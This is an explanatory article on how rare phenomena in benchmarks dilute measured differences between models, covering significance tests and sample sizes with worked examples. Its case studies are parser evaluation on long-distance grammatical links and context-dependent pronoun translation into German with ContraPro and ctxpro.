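# Why evaluation benchmarks with sparse target phenomena can hide real differences between models

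## How a rare phenomenon shrinks a measured difference

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare machine-learning models. They usually report an aggregate score, which is averaged over the whole set and is most often the percentage of items a model gets right. Every item has the same weight in this average, so the more items require an ability, the more that ability affects the score. An ability that few items require, such as linking a verb to a subject thirty words earlier, has very little effect, however much it matters to the people who will use the model.

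Suppose two models answer the same 10,000 test questions. The first model scores 20 percentage points higher than the second on 100 of the questions, and they do equally well on the other 9,900. The first model therefore gets 20 more questions right, so its overall score is 0.2 percentage points higher. A leaderboard that rounds to whole points would usually show a tie.

Call the kind of input an evaluator wants to compare models on the target phenomenon. Its frequency, f, is the share of test items in which it occurs (or, for some tests of language models, the share of tokens, the word fragments in which such models process text). Let d be the difference between the two models on items with the phenomenon, and e the difference on all the other items. In a set of N items, the fN items with the phenomenon give the first model fN·d extra correct answers, and the remaining (1−f)N items give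 it (1−f)N·e. Dividing the total by N gives the aggregate difference:

D = f·d + (1−f)·e

In the example, f is 0.01, d is 0.20 and e is zero, so D is 0.002. Whenever e is zero, the formula reduces to D = f·d, so the measured difference shrinks in proportion to f, an effect called dilution. A 20-point difference shrinks to 2 points if the phenomenon occurs in a tenth of the items, and to 0.02 points if it occurs in a thousandth.

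The same arithmetic holds for any number of item types. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat difficulty as a continuous scale. They write the gap between two models as the average of the gaps at each level of difficulty, weighted by the benchmark's mix of items. Two models that tie on easy questions and differ on hard ones will look nearly equal on a benchmark with mostly easy questions. In medical imaging, a closely related problem is called "hidden stratification", which *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. A classifier can reach excellent overall accuracy and still consistently miss a rare, aggressive subtype of cancer.

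### Noise, pairing and power

More data does not undo dilution. Increasing a test from 10,000 items to a million cuts the random error in the estimate of D to a tenth, but the estimate still centres on 0.2 points because the new items contain the phenomenon in the same proportion as the old ones. To measure d, an evaluator has to look at the phenomenon separately, either with a subset score, computed only on the items that contain it, or with a targeted test set, built so that most or all items contain it.

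More data can settle whether D differs from zero, and the answer depends on how noisy the comparison is. The least noisy ordinary design is a paired comparison, where both models answer the same items. Each item then has one of four outcomes: both models are right, both are wrong, only the first is right, or only the second is right. The first two outcomes don't show which model is better. Items that exactly one model gets right are called discordant.

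The standard significance test for this design, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the discordant items. If two models are equally good, these items should split about evenly between them. Let b be the number of items that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The difference is significant at the conventional 5% level if (b−c)²/(b+c) exceeds 3.84. A split of 13 to 3 gives 6.25, which is significant, while a split of 9 to 7 gives 0.25, far below the threshold.

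Testing both models on the same items greatly reduces the number of items needed, because most of the variation in test scores comes from some items being harder than others, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. On 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that an unpaired design would typically need a little over twice as many items as a paired one. This reduction depends on the items being the same for both models. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes having to discard a planned pairing because one arm of the experiment altered the code repository before the system saw it, so that only the task labels still matched.

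Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, which means missing one in five real differences of that size. The same calculation also gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test set would detect with the chosen power, which is more useful for reading a leaderboard. If two models differ by half a point on a test set with a minimum detectable effect of 2 points, the result is weak evidence about true differences smaller than 2 points and no evidence that the models are equal.

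### How many items a comparison needs

Each item scores +1 if only the first model gets it right, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. D is the average score. The squared scores are 1 for discordant items and 0 for the rest, so their average is the overall discordance rate, and the variance of the scores is that rate minus D². If q1 is the discordance rate among items with the phenomenon and q0 is the rate among items without it (the background disagreement), then the overall rate is f·q1 + (1−f)·q0.

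A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed difference at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the observed difference to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference has to sit another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, at 2.80 standard errors in all. The square of 2.80 is about 7.85, and solving for the number of items gives:

n = 7.85·[f·q1 + (1−f)·q0 − D²]/D²

This is the general formula Kotawala uses, with the discordance rate split into its two parts. Kotawala tested the general version on real leaderboard data by drawing a thousand samples of the prescribed size for each of three pairs of models. McNemar's test detected the known difference in 80% to 83% of the trials.

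Suppose the two models, again with f at 1%, d at 0.20 and e at zero, disagree on 30% of the items that contain the phenomenon. With a 20-point lead, the first model alone is right on 25% of those items and the second alone on 5%. On a targeted set every item contains the phenomenon, so D equals d, and the formula gives 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.04)/0.04, or about 50 items. On an ordinary set D is 0.002, and the evaluator needs about 5,900 items if the models never disagree on items without the phenomenon. If they disagree on 10% of those other items, for unrelated reasons that favour neither model, the evaluator needs about 200,000.

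| Frequency of the phenomenon | Aggregate difference | Items needed, q0 = 0 | Items needed, q0 = 0.01 | Items needed, q0 = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (targeted set) | 20 points | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 2 points | 580 | 760 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 5,900 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 59,000 | 2 million | 20 million |

The values in the q0 = 0 column grow tenfold with each row, as one would expect if the extra items add neither information nor noise. A set of 5,900 items contains 59 instances of the phenomenon, roughly the number that the targeted set needs. An evaluator has to read through 100 items to find each relevant one, so the required set size grows as 1/f. The formula gives the same result, since f·q1 divided by (f·d)² is q1/(f·d²).

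Background disagreement makes the irrelevant items a source of noise. The 200,000-item set contains 2,000 instances of the phenomenon. The first model alone is right on 500 of them and the second alone on 100, a lead of 400 items that would be overwhelming by itself. But the remaining 198,000 items produce another 19,800 discordant items. These split evenly between the models on average, with a random imbalance whose standard deviation is about 140 items. Including the smaller contribution from the phenomenon itself brings the total to 143. A lead of 400 is 2.8 times that, just enough for 80% power. In the formula, the background term is (1−f)·q0 divided by (f·d)², which grows as 1/f² when f is small. Halving the frequency from 1% to 0.5% therefore raises the requirement from 200,000 items to about 790,000. With these discordance rates, the background becomes the larger source of noise once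 the phenomenon falls below a quarter of the items, so in most realistic cases of a rare phenomenon, the required number of items rises steeply as the frequency falls.

The figure of 50 items for the targeted set is rough because it relies on a normal approximation, and 50 items at 30% discordance yield only about 15 discordant items. The number needed also depends on the version of McNemar's test. The exact version computes coin-toss probabilities directly, and Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that it has considerably less power than the ordinary version. In this example, the exact test has about a 71% chance of detecting the difference with 51 items and needs roughly 60 to reach 80%. Even 60 is far fewer than 200,000, so a rough approximation is enough for this comparison.

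A more serious caveat is that the formula treats items as independent. Questions on one topic, or built from one template, tend to favour the same model. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, Kotawala's estimate rose from about 430 items to about 13,600 after accounting for how the gap between the models was concentrated in particular subjects. Similarly, 50 variations on a single sentence amount to fewer than 50 independent items.

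A small ordinary set may also miss the phenomenon altogether. If items are a random sample, the chance that n of them contain no instance is (1−f)^n. For a 1% phenomenon, that is 61% with 50 items, 37% with 100, and still 5% with 300. The same formula gives the chance that a safety test finds no failures. When a set has no instances, d does not affect the score, and running the models again on the same items will not change that. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for difficulty. If a model improves only within a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no items, in the worst case the chance of detecting the improvement never exceeds the test's false-alarm rate, no matter how many times the evaluator runs the benchmark.

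Sampling more answers per question can still help. Jarmak reports a worked example by Miller in which it reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5% by making the estimate for each question steadier. This addresses randomness in the model's answers but not the choice of questions, so Jarmak warns that more runs can narrow the uncertainty around the wrong population.

### How much real models disagree

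The number of items needed in the more demanding case depends heavily on q0. Kotawala published counts of discordant items for the nine pairs of adjacent models in a top-ten ranking on MMLU-Pro. The models are fairly old and open-weight. Two close relatives, both from the Calme family, differed in correctness on 52 of the 12,032 questions, or 0.4%. Two unrelated models, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, differed on 3,134, or 26%. These rates cover the whole benchmark, but for a phenomenon in 1% of items the background rate would be almost the same. In the example above, the low rate would require about 14,000 items and the high rate about 510,000. The 10% assumed there is an ordinary value for two models with different origins.

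*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports higher and more widely quoted figures. It compared the answers of many language models on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17% to 65% of the GPQA questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the ranges were 16% to 38% on MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% on GPQA. The study used fixed prompts and deterministic decoding, so random sampling does not explain the disagreement.

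These figures are only an upper bound on discordance, so they cannot be used directly as q0 in the sample-size formula. Yang and Wang count every question on which two models choose different answers, including questions where one picks wrong answer B and the other picks wrong answer D. Both models score zero on such a question, so it is not discordant and adds no noise to the comparison of their accuracies. The distinction matters more for weak models, because they have more chances to be wrong in different ways. The figures do show that equal scores are poor evidence of equal behaviour, which was Yang and Wang's point.

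Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that a benchmark with many items that are easy for current models needs a "dramatically larger" evaluation set to reach adequate power. Easy items, meaning those that both models get right, dilute the measured difference but add no background disagreement, so the number of items needed grows as 1/f. They are therefore much less harmful than irrelevant hard items on which the models disagree at random.

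In Bowman and Dahl's example, a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which also removes 5% of the errors, takes about a hundred times more. The second improvement does need more items, but a hundredfold increase looks too large for a paired comparison. That factor follows if the discordance rate, the share of items that only one model gets right, stays the same while the difference shrinks tenfold. Models at 98% and 98.1%, however, can differ in correctness on at most 3.9% of items, the sum of their error rates. If disagreements become rarer in proportion to errors, the increase is closer to tenfold, which is still large for a benchmark whose remaining value lies in its last few hard items.

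### What surveys of power have found

The best-known attempt to measure statistical power across the field, now dated, is *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020). It examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that was then a standard benchmark. For each task, it estimated the smallest improvement over the best model that the test set could detect with 80% power, and compared this with the average improvement claimed in published papers. On MRPC, a paraphrase task with 1,725 test items, the smallest detectable improvement was 1.62 points, while the average claimed gain was 0.63. On SST-2, a sentiment task with 1,821 items, the figures were 1.02 and 0.57. Only the larger test sets could reliably detect gains of the size typically claimed. On QQP, with 390,965 items, the smallest detectable improvement was 0.11 points and the average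 claimed gain was 0.36.

Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues estimated the inputs to such tests and concluded that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. For machine translation, they estimated that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences had about a 75% chance of detecting a one-point difference in BLEU, the standard measure of word overlap with a reference translation. They also warned that when a low-powered test does find a significant result, the published gain tends to exaggerate the true one, because only unusually large estimates reach significance.

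Card and colleagues studied improvements in the aggregate score, whatever their source, but the dilution formula lets us apply their estimates to rare phenomena. A phenomenon in 1% of SST-2 items could move the aggregate by at most one point, and only if a model went from getting every instance wrong to getting every instance right. The minimum detectable effect was 1.02 points, so on their estimate, no improvement confined to such a phenomenon could have reached 80% power on that test set. Even on QQP, which has more than two hundred times as many items, accuracy on a phenomenon that rare would have had to change by at least about 11 points to reach the same power.

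Benchmarks of a few hundred items remain common, and papers introducing the more careful ones now report the smallest difference they can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), which introduces a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, includes a table of detectable differences for a set of that size at a 1% significance level. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average, or about a dozen questions. The smallest detectable difference is also 3.6 points, so practically all of those questions would have to favor the same system for a difference to be detected. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, which is below that threshold.

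In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) put the minimum detectable effect of a 200-question subset at 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers on long-video question answering report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions. Lin then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from a full set of 900, and in 35.8% of them the method that was better on the full set scored worse. The difference on the full set was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so part of the 35.8% reflects the lack of a clear winner, which someone who ran only one subset could not have known.

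### Dilution, low power, cancellation and reversal

A small gap between two scores can have several causes, and it helps to name them separately because they have different remedies.

Dilution comes from the mix of items, so it persists at any sample size unless the evaluator changes the mix or scores the phenomenon separately. Removing it doesn't guarantee enough statistical power, because noise can also hide differences in undiluted comparisons. For example, an ordinary set of 2,000 items contains about 20 instances of a 1% phenomenon. Scoring only those 20 restores the expected difference to the full 20 points, but with so few items and 30% discordance, the minimum detectable effect is about 29 points. The subset score therefore measures the right quantity but is too noisy to detect a 20-point difference reliably.

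Cancellation occurs when e has the opposite sign to d, so that gains in one place offset losses in another. When the phenomenon is rare, a loss too small to notice on the other items can cancel a large gain. A 20-point gain on 1% of the items disappears from the aggregate if the same model is about 0.2 points worse on the other 99%. Adding more items doesn't help, because the true value of D is zero. McNemar's test will correctly find no difference between the averages, even though the models differ in ways that matter to someone.

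The models in sixth and seventh place in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data seem to have differences that cancel out. Arcee-Blitz correctly answered 1,449 questions that Homer-Qwen2.5-72B missed, and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 1,439 that Arcee-Blitz missed, so nearly 2,900 disagreements left a gap of only 0.08 points. Kotawala found that the differences between the two models clustered by subject more than they would if the disagreements were scattered at random. Since those differences sum to almost nothing, each model must have led in some subjects. More generally, Jarmak points out that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, from a few large swings, or from a trade in which each system solves different tasks. Distinguishing between these requires item-by-item results.

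If the losses elsewhere are a little larger, the aggregate favours the model that is worse on the phenomenon. Suppose the first model keeps its 20-point lead on the 1% and is one point worse on everything else. Its aggregate score is then 0.8 points lower. A larger test set is worse for an evaluator who cares about the phenomenon, because it is more likely to make the wrong ranking statistically significant. With 10% background disagreement and about 13,000 items, a significance test will favour the second model four times out of five.

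That ranking is right for a user whose inputs resemble the test set and for whom all errors are equally serious. A user who meets the phenomenon in a larger share of inputs can weight the subset scores by that share. In this example, the first model becomes the better choice once the share passes about 5%.

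## Parsers and long-distance grammatical links

A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, including which words form phrases and which nouns are each verb's subject and object. In the 2000s, much language software ran a parser first and built on its output. Researchers competed to make parsers more accurate, but the standard average score revealed little about how badly parsers handled some sentences.

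To score a parser, researchers compared its output with the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts in which linguists had marked the structure of every sentence by hand. Under the usual measure, Parseval, a phrase in the parser's output is correct if it covers the same words as a hand-marked phrase and has the same label, such as "noun phrase". Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, recall is the share of the hand-marked phrases that the parser found, and the F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. By 2009 the best parsers had F-scores above 90% on newspaper text. Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009) warned in *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation* that such scores could make parsing look almost solved.

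They were concerned with unbounded dependencies, which are grammatical links that can span any number of clauses. In "I wrote the paper", the object follows its verb. In "the paper which I wrote", the paper is still the thing written, but the word comes before the verb and leaves a gap after it. More clauses can come between "paper" and "wrote", as in "the paper which you said the editor thinks I wrote".

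The treebank marks the gap with an invisible symbol called a trace. Many parsers made no use of traces, and the usual Parseval scoring leaves them out, so a parser can get every phrase in "the paper which I wrote" right without linking "wrote" to "paper". Some other measures count grammatical links instead of phrases. They include this link, but it is only one of about twenty in a typical sentence, so missing it barely lowers the score.

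### The 2009 test set

Rimell and colleagues built a targeted test set covering seven constructions with unbounded dependencies. For each construction, they collected about 100 sentences, kept 80 for testing and used the rest to check the parsers' settings. The questions came from a question-answering competition, and all the other sentences came from the treebank, about half from the *Wall Street Journal* and half from the Brown corpus, which covers many genres.

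To find the treebank sentences, they searched for the traces typical of each construction. They kept the search patterns broad and read every candidate themselves, which also gave reliable counts of how often each construction occurs. They annotated only the long-distance links because annotating whole sentences would have taken too long.

They then ran five parsers on the set. C&C and Enju use detailed grammars designed to represent these links. Stanford is a typical treebank parser that ignores traces. DCU adds long-distance links to another parser's output. RASP uses a hand-written grammar with no information about which verbs take an object. The table shows the percentage of links that each parser recovered.

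| Construction | Example | Sentences containing it | C&C | Enju | Stanford | DCU | RASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative | the paper which I wrote | 1.4% | 59.3 | 47.3 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 16.5 |
| Reduced object relative | the paper I wrote | 2.8% | 62.6 | 65.9 | 1.1 | 41.8 | 1.1 |
| Subject relative | the instrument that measures depth | 7.4% | 80.0 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
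| Free relative | I heard what she said | 1.3% | 72.6 | 76.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 17.9 |
| Object question | What did you eat? | not counted | 27.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Right node raising | Mary saw and Susan bought the book | 1.2% | 49.4 | 47.1 | 45.4 | 40.8 | 34.5 |
| Subject of an embedded clause | the plan that she considered foolish | 0.4% | 22.4 | 32.9 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| All links | | | 53.6 | 54.4 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 25.3 |

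The parsers differed most on reduced relatives, where C&C recovered 62.6% of the links and Stanford 1.1%. These percentages are consistent with C&C finding 57 of 91 links and Stanford finding one. Distance does not explain Stanford's low score, because the two ends of these links were 3.4 words apart on average, closer than in subject relatives, where Stanford scored 74.7%. Rimell and colleagues thought Stanford would improve if its statistical model used the treebank's traces, as C&C and Enju did through their grammars.

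This 61-point lead on reduced relatives would raise a parser's overall score by only about 0.08 points. Reduced relatives occur in 2.8% of sentences, and the average sentence has a little over 20 links, so they account for roughly 0.13% of all links.

C&C also came with a separate model for questions, which raised its score on object questions from 27.5% to 81.2% and its overall score to 59.7%, the highest in the study. The parser's grammar could evidently represent these links, but its ordinary training text contained few questions.

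In the sentences set aside for development, C&C missed 59 of 174 links, and Rimell and colleagues attributed 21 of those errors to ordinary attachment mistakes rather than to the long-distance link itself. For example, in a sentence about carrying buckets of water from a spring "which he poured into the copper boiler", C&C handled the relative clause correctly but attached it to "spring" instead of "buckets". Parsers make such mistakes throughout ordinary text, so general progress on attachment would also raise scores on this test.

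Rimell and colleagues scored the output largely by hand, because each parser labels links in its own way. They gave credit if the parser linked the right two words and its label at least distinguished active subjects, passive subjects, objects and adjuncts (optional modifiers). They also accepted answers they could infer from other links. For example, DCU gave the link between "buckets" and "placed" only a generic label, but they counted it as correct because two other links showed that "buckets" was the object. With scoring this lenient, differences in notation are unlikely to explain the low results. However, another judge might score the output differently.

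The test also measures only recall, so a program that returned every possible pair of words with every possible label would score 100%. Rimell and colleagues therefore assumed that each parser ran in its normal mode and that its developers had measured its precision on a full corpus. This is a limited safeguard, because if a parser proposes slightly too many long-distance links, the false ones are also rare and barely affect overall precision, just as the true ones barely affect overall recall.

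### Comparing the results with overall accuracy

Rimell and colleagues' study shows directly that the five parsers were weak on these links and differed widely from one another. It does not list the parsers' overall scores beside these results, so it does not show that two parsers with equal overall scores performed differently on these links, or that the overall ranking was wrong.

In 2010 Nivre, Rimell and two colleagues ran the test on MaltParser and MSTParser. The 2009 study had left out parsers of this type because they return only local links, so an evaluator has to infer the long-distance ones. MaltParser builds its analysis step by step, while MSTParser scores whole structures. *End-to-end Graph-based TAG Parsing with Neural Networks* (Kasai, Frank and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2011 study that found the two approaches about equally accurate overall. It also reprints the 2010 results,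 in which MaltParser recovered 48.0% of the long-distance links and MSTParser 49.7%.

Parsers with similar overall accuracy therefore nearly tied on the targeted set as well. MaltParser led on four constructions and MSTParser on three, so some differences cancelled out in the total. The largest gap was on subjects of embedded clauses, where MSTParser got 32 of 85 links right (37.6%) and MaltParser got 20 (23.5%). By McNemar's test, a 12-link lead is significant only if the parsers disagreed on at most 36 of the 85 links, and the totals don't show how often they disagreed. This gap was also picked out after the fact as the largest of seven. The follow-up is suggestive, but it isn't a clear case of equal overall scores hiding a real difference.

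Kasai and colleagues tested a new parser and a 2017 predecessor on both the ordinary treebank test section and the 2009 set. On the ordinary section, the new parser got 91.9% of links right and the old one 89.7%, a gap of 2.2 points. The gap was 5.5 points on the 2009 set (64.9% against 59.4%) and 12.1 points on object relatives (72.5% against 60.4%). The ordinary score ranked the parsers correctly but didn't show how much better the new one was at object relatives.

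Counting errors instead of points gained changes the comparison. The new parser made 21% fewer errors than the old one on ordinary text, 14% fewer on the 2009 set and 31% fewer on object relatives. It gained more points on long-distance links than on links in general, mainly because the old parser made more errors on them.

The total for the 2009 set is an average, so it depends on the mix of constructions. Nguyen, van Schijndel and Schuler (2012), in *Accurate Unbounded Dependency Recovery using Generalized Categorial Grammars*, reported 54.6% for their parser, just above Enju's 54.4%. But their figure is the plain average of seven construction scores, while the 2009 totals pool all the links. The published percentages are consistent with 700 links, of which 174 come from right node raising, where the new parser did worst (26.4%). If its results are pooled in the same way, its total is about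 51%, which is below Enju's. That gap of 3 points may not mean much either, because Nguyen and colleagues scored their output automatically, which they describe as less generous than the manual method.

### How much weight a rare construction deserves

One could object that the ordinary score is fine, because a construction that occurs in one sentence in a hundred should perhaps have little influence on the choice of a parser.

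Rimell and colleagues replied, first, that the constructions are less rare as a group than individually. If they occur independently of one another, more than 10% of sentences contain at least one. The figures in the table give about 14%, but this falls to about 7% without subject relatives, which the better parsers already handled fairly well.

The share of sentences also overstates how much these long-distance links count in most overall scores, which are based on links. A hundred treebank sentences contain roughly 15 of them among some 2,200 links, or about 0.7%. Rimell and colleagues accepted that unbounded dependencies will always make up "a fraction of a percent" of the links in any corpus, too few to have much effect on an overall score.

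Rimell and colleagues' main argument was therefore about meaning. Applications such as question answering must identify who did what to whom, and a missed long-distance link can reverse the answer. Their example is the question "What do frogs eat?" A system that takes "what" for the subject will look for things that eat frogs and answer "Herons". Such questions are rare in newspapers, but users will still object to the wrong answer. The researchers also expected the problem to become more noticeable as parsers improved, because occasional strange errors would disturb users more in a system that otherwise seemed competent.

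This argument works well for question answering, where the construction is also much more common than in news text, but not for every application. The earlier trade-off set a 20-point lead on the phenomenon against a one-point loss on everything else. At a frequency of 0.7%, that trade is worthwhile only if an error on a long-distance link is at least about seven times as harmful as an ordinary error. That is plausible for a system that answers questions, but much less plausible for one that only needs to find noun phrases in news articles, so the objection holds there.

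One wrong link can spoil a sentence's meaning, and counting whole sentences instead of links would raise the frequency from 0.7% to about 14%. But many sentences with a missed long-distance link would have counted as wrong anyway, because C&C analysed only 32.9% of test sentences without any error (Clark, 2021, *Something Old, Something New*).

### Later parsers and language models

Twelve years after co-writing the 2009 study, Clark replaced the C&C parser's statistical components with neural networks. Its overall F-score on the treebank's 1,913-sentence development section rose from 85.3% to 93.0%. That section has only 26 links between a noun and the pronoun of an object relative clause. The original parser had an F-score of 75% on these links, and the new one recovered all 26. The kinds of link Clark lists total 25,772, so this improvement accounts for less than 0.03 points of the overall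 gain.

A perfect score on 26 links is limited evidence, because a parser with a true success rate of 89% would achieve it about one time in twenty. The sentences also came from the same newspaper as the training data, whereas half of the 2009 treebank sentences came from other genres. Still, the result is some evidence against the worry that work on overall accuracy would not improve the hard constructions. Object relatives improved along with everything else, even though Clark had not aimed the new components at them.

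Bender, Flickinger and colleagues (2011) extended the targeted approach in *Parser Evaluation over Local and Non-Local Deep Dependencies in Large Corpora*. They collected 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of ten grammatical phenomena, some of which involve only local links.

Clark noted that by 2021 large language models had largely replaced systems built on parsers. These models don't output a grammatical analysis, so researchers test how they handle long-distance links by examining the probabilities they assign to words. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) includes sets of sentences in four versions, with and without a gap, and checks whether these probabilities change as the grammar requires. In the harder sets, the link crosses three or four levels of embedded clauses.

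## Translations that depend on an earlier sentence

Some grammatical links cross sentence boundaries, and a program that translates one sentence at a time cannot take them into account. German nouns are masculine, feminine or neuter, and a pronoun has to match the noun it stands for, so English "it" becomes *er* for a masculine noun, *sie* for a feminine one and *es* for a neuter one. Suppose a film character mentions a bat and then says, "It could get tangled in your hair." The German word for bat, *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so "it" has to become *sie*. If the character had mentioned a scarf (*der Schal*, masculine), "it" in the same English sentence would have to become *er*.

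For a long time most translation systems worked sentence by sentence, so they had to guess how to translate "it", and their training data made *es* the best guess. Müller, Rios and colleagues reported in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018) that "it" corresponded to *es* about 33% of the time in their training data, to *sie* 8%, to *er* 6%, and to other German words the rest of the time. A wrong guess usually gives a sentence that is correct German by itself, so only someone who remembers the previous sentence will notice the error.

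### How BLEU and COMET treat a wrong pronoun

Researchers usually compare translation systems by BLEU or COMET. BLEU measures what share of the output's words, over a whole test set, also occur in a human reference translation, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, lowered if the output is too short. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It predicts a quality score from the original sentence, the translation and the reference.

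A rough calculation shows how little pronouns affect BLEU. Suppose a test set has 10,000 sentences of 20 words each, 65 of the sentences contain an "it" that depends on an earlier sentence, and a system gets all 65 pronouns wrong but otherwise matches the reference exactly. Each wrong pronoun mismatches one word and at most two word pairs, three triples and four four-word sequences. In total, that is 65 of 200,000 words and at most 260 of 170,000 four-word sequences, so BLEU falls by no more than about 0.09 points out of 100. Card and colleagues estimate that typical test sets can fail to detect even a one-point difference.

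The effect of a single word on a COMET score is harder to predict, because a neural network computes the score. But a test set's COMET score is the average of its sentence scores, so those 65 sentences have only 0.65% of the weight.

### ContraPro

Müller and colleagues therefore built ContraPro, a targeted test set of 12,000 items for translating "it" into German. Earlier pronoun test suites, such as Liane Guillou and Christian Hardmeier's PROTEST (2016), consisted of hand-picked examples. Müller and colleagues thought these suites were useful for analysis but too small for confident comparisons between systems.

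ContraPro uses contrastive pairs, each consisting of a correct translation and a copy with one deliberate error. Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, had used simple rules to make 97,000 such pairs for English and German. The method works because a neural translation system can assign a probability to any translation, including one it would not have produced.

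Müller and colleagues took their sentences from OpenSubtitles, a large collection of film and television subtitles in many languages. Software matched the words of each English line with those of its German translation and linked each pronoun to its antecedent, the noun it referred to. They kept a pair of lines only if "it" matched *er*, *sie* or *es*, both pronouns had an antecedent, and the two antecedents matched each other. The German software could not handle *es*, so for those cases they relied on the English links alone. These conditions removed most candidates, and they drew 4,000 random examples of each German pronoun from the rest. In 9,600 of the 12,000 items, the antecedent is in an earlier sentence, usually the one just before.

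Each item also has two wrong versions, which use the other two pronouns and change any possessives to match so that the sentence stays grammatical. A system passes an item if it gives the true translation a higher probability than both wrong versions. Choosing at random would score 33%, and so would always preferring *es*.

They tested recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence word by word, and Transformers, the newer design behind today's language models. The table shows six of their systems, with BLEU scores that ignore capitalization.

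| System | Context available | BLEU, news 2017 | BLEU, news 2018 | BLEU, ContraPro sentences | Pronoun accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent baseline | none | 23.7 | 34.2 | 19.9 | 44% |
| Recurrent, separate context encoders | previous English and German sentence | 23.6 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 52% |
| Recurrent, sentences joined together | previous English and German sentence | 24.4 | 35.0 | 20.8 | 53% |
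| Recurrent, combination of both designs | previous English and German sentence | 24.8 | 34.7 | 20.7 | 60% |
| Transformer baseline | none | 24.6 | 35.4 | 21.1 | 47% |
| Transformer with context encoder | previous English sentence | 25.3 | 36.5 | 21.7 | 49% |

The best system for pronouns beat the recurrent baseline by 16 points in accuracy and by 0.5 to 1.1 points in BLEU. Nearly all the accuracy gain came from the two less common pronouns. Accuracy rose from 17% to 45% on *er* and from 31% to 48% on *sie*, but only from 85% to 87% on *es*, which the baseline already tended to produce.

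The first two rows are the kind of example that the parser studies lacked. The system with separate context encoders has practically the same BLEU score as the baseline on two of the three sets and a slightly lower one on the third, yet it is 8 points more accurate on pronouns, a lead of about 960 items out of 12,000. A lead that large would be highly significant by McNemar's test even if the two systems had disagreed on every item.

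A system with a higher BLEU score can also be worse at translating pronouns. The Transformer with a context encoder has the highest BLEU on all three sets, but its pronoun accuracy is 11 points below that of the best recurrent system. Its accuracy is 75% when the antecedent is in the same sentence and 43% when it is not, compared with 65% and 58% for the recurrent system. One likely reason for the 43% is that this Transformer has access only to the previous English sentence, while the right pronoun depends on which German noun the translation used.

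### Counting the cases with ctxpro

ContraPro covers one English word and one language pair. Wicks and Post (2023), in *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, extended the approach to seven languages and several other phenomena. Their program, ctxpro, applies hand-written rules to texts that exist in both languages. To find cases where "it" should become *sie*, it goes through these steps:

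1. Match the words of each English line with the words of its German translation.
2. Keep the matches in which the English word is the pronoun "it".
3. Of those, keep the ones in which the German word is the pronoun *sie*.
4. Search the English text for the expression that "it" refers to.
5. Keep the case only if that expression is a noun and not another pronoun.
6. Find the German word that matches this noun.
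7. Keep the case only if that word is a feminine singular noun.

Other rules cover the remaining genders and grammatical cases. A second group of rules finds ellipsis, where English leaves out a verb that the other language needs. In "I can't lose my voice. You won't," a Polish translator has to repeat "lose" in the second sentence. The program looks for "do", "will" or "would" translated as something other than their usual equivalents, which suggests that the translator filled in a missing verb. The formality rules collect pronouns that translate "you", because German distinguishes the familiar *du* from the polite *Sie*.

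The rules run on any translated text, so they can also be used to estimate how common these cases are. In 22.5 million lines of English–German subtitles, ctxpro found about 147,000 gender cases (0.65% of lines) and 4,414 ellipsis cases (0.02%). Neither phenomenon reached 1% in any of the seven languages. These are probably underestimates, because the rules discard cases the software cannot resolve. In the standard English–German news test sets from 2019 to 2022, gender cases were more common, at 135 of 6,454 lines (2.1%), but there was only one ellipsis case.

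To check that the selected items depend on context, Wicks and Post ran them through DeepL, a commercial translator, once sentence by sentence and once with up to five sentences of context. They counted a translation as correct if it contained the expected word. With context, accuracy on German gender rose from 48.1% to 73.3%.

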